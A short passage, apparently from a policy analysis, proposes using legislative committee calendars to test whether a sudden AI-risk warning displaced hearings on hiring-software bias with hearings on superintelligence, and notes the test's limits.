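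The timing of a sudden warning offers a better chance to detect displacement. Committee calendars from before September 2026 list the AI hearings legislators had planned, and later calendars show which ones took place. If hearings on hiring software disappeared in the weeks after Coxon resigned and hearings on superintelligence replaced them, that would be fairly direct evidence of displacement. Most state legislatures had finished for the year by then, so the test would have to rely on Congress and the few states still in session. It would also miss any bill on bias that a legislator considered but never wrote.
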